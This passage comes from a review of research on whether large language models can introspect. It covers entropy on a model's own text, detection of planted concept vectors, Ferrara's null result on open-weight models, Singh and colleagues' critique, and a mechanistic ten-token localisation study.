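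Five instruction-tuned models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, each answered 20 prompts. Every model then processed all the answers. Each had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, so the reason cannot just be that one model writes more predictable text. The difference was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The base version of Llama did not show the difference.

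A model can predict more confidently after its own text without anything like recognising the author. Its own text consists mostly of words it found likely, and unsurprising input tends to make its next prediction more confident. Asvin G. and Lindsey found a representation of how surprising the latest token was, and steering towards greater surprise raised the entropy of the model's predictions. They argue that this mechanism explains at least part of the effect.

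The verdict about inserted openings did not depend on that representation. It did not change when the researchers applied only the part of the cache swap's effect that lay along the directions for surprise and entropy. Applying only the remainder reproduced the full change. The model's predictions can therefore depend on who wrote the text through one mechanism, while its explicit report uses another. So a model that behaves differently on its own text may still be unable to report correctly whether it wrote that text.

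### Detecting a planted concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also asks models directly about changes to their activations. Lindsey told the models that researchers might inject a thought, added a direction representing one of 50 words to their activations, and asked whether they noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the word. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection, though a false-alarm rate of up to about 3% could still produce that result.

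Lindsey found no increase in "yes" answers when planting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, which suggests that planting a direction does not generally make a model more inclined to answer "yes". The success rate was still 18% when the prompt also invited the model to name a concept of its choice if it noticed nothing, which let it mention the planted word without claiming to detect a thought. The evidence was weaker when the question was less specific. Asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 said yes in 42% of trials with a planted concept and 20% without, but only two of the 50 replies with a planted concept hinted at what it was.

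Open-weight models did much worse in Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, a study of eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered a model's activations while it worked on ordinary benchmark questions, and asked whether its computation had changed. The design varies what the model can draw on:

- In the immediate condition, the question comes before the model has written anything, so there is no reply for it to inspect.
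- In the delayed condition, the model finishes the task first and can see both the task and its own reply.
- In the masked version of the delayed condition, the task and the reply are missing from the context. Comparing the two delayed versions separates the effect of the delay from the effect of reading the reply.

Every altered run had a matching run with no alteration. Ferrara scored the answers with AUC and with a measure from signal detection theory:

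d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Here H is the share of altered runs in which the model reports a change, F is the share of unaltered runs in which it reports one, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If H is 60% and F is 20%, d′ is about 1.1. If both are 60%, d′ is zero, as it is whenever the two rates are equal, even if both are high.

Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUC was 0.5007, almost exactly chance. Varying the timing, layer and kind of alteration in another 19,520 measurements on three models did not change the conclusion. Because the models could not report a change even immediately, the delayed condition cannot show whether they would lose the information over time or recover it from their own text.

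Information about the alteration was available inside the network. Probes detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, and a model trained for this task identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered test runs. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the yes/no answer never varied, but the model's stated confidence was lower after an alteration, with an AUC of 0.647. An answer that never varies has an AUC of 0.5 whatever happens in the network. Ferrara's result is therefore good evidence that the models' yes/no answers are useless for detecting such changes, but weaker evidence that nothing about the changes reaches their output.

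### The case against introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that even successful reports in such experiments do not establish introspection. In their view, introspection requires both privileged access to internal states and second-order computation, in which the network represents those states as internal states. They compare this to a computer program that can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory, rather than one that only uses those values.

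They also found that input embeddings were enough for another task, as they had been for the labelled-sentence task. In this one, models had to predict whether their activations favoured a fact they had learned or a contradictory statement in the prompt. Simple probes given only the input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well as the models. For Gemma-3-27B, the probes were right 50% to 57% of the time on the two versions of the task, and the model was right 42% to 48% of the time.

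Detecting a planted concept while the text stays fixed requires privileged access. To test for second-order computation, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any direct change to its activations. Four open-weight models often classified these concepts as planted, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two cases. The models may therefore detect only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used. In another of Lindsey's experiments, all the Claude models did well above chance at both naming a planted word and copying out the sentence where Lindsey had planted it, so they do not simply confuse planted concepts with text.

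Morris and Plunkett raised a related objection in 2025, which they call causal bypassing. An intervention can produce the right report without acting through the state the report describes. For example, a direction for risk-taking might make the word "risk-seeking" more likely without changing any preference. Singh and colleagues give the similar example of a rule that reports an alteration whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very accurate without representing anything about the state it responds to.

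*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* uses a harder task that addresses some of these objections. The prompt lists ten labelled tokens, and the researchers either plant a concept at one of them or change nothing. The model has to give the label of the altered token, or answer "none" if nothing was changed. The text is the same in every case and only the first token of the answer counts, so the model cannot work out the answer from its own writing. Neither a general bias towards "yes" nor a tendency to mention the planted concept would help it pick the right label. The table shows averages over six kinds of label.

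| Model | Correct label after planting | Correct "none" without planting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing at random among the ten labels would be right 10% of the time. But false alarms were common in some versions. With digits in shuffled order, Llama answered "none" in only 13% of unaltered runs.

The researchers also traced how the networks produced the answer. Changing the output of 32 attention heads in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of the total, affected whether the model reported any change. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the label, and when the researchers redirected them to another token, that token's label became the most common answer. The report therefore depends on identifiable steps inside the network, which accuracy alone could not show.

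Random directions of the same size did not lead the models to the right label, which counts against the idea that the models were responding only to the size of the activations. But the researchers kept the 300 concepts that each model located best in preliminary tests, and chose the layer and strength that worked best. This selection biases the comparison in favour of the concepts, and means the success rates apply only to selected cases. It may also help explain why these models did so much better than the ones Ferrara tested.

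*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* accepts that the models may be detecting anomalies, and argues that this counts as introspective access if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the planted state into words. Singh and colleagues use a stricter definition, so the disagreement is partly about what to call the ability. For self-reports about preferences, the content of the report matters more than whether it is called introspection, because a mechanism that signals only that something is unusual could not tell a user whether the model favours gambles. The ten-token task requires models to say where a change occurred but not what it was, so it leaves open whether these models could report the content of a state.
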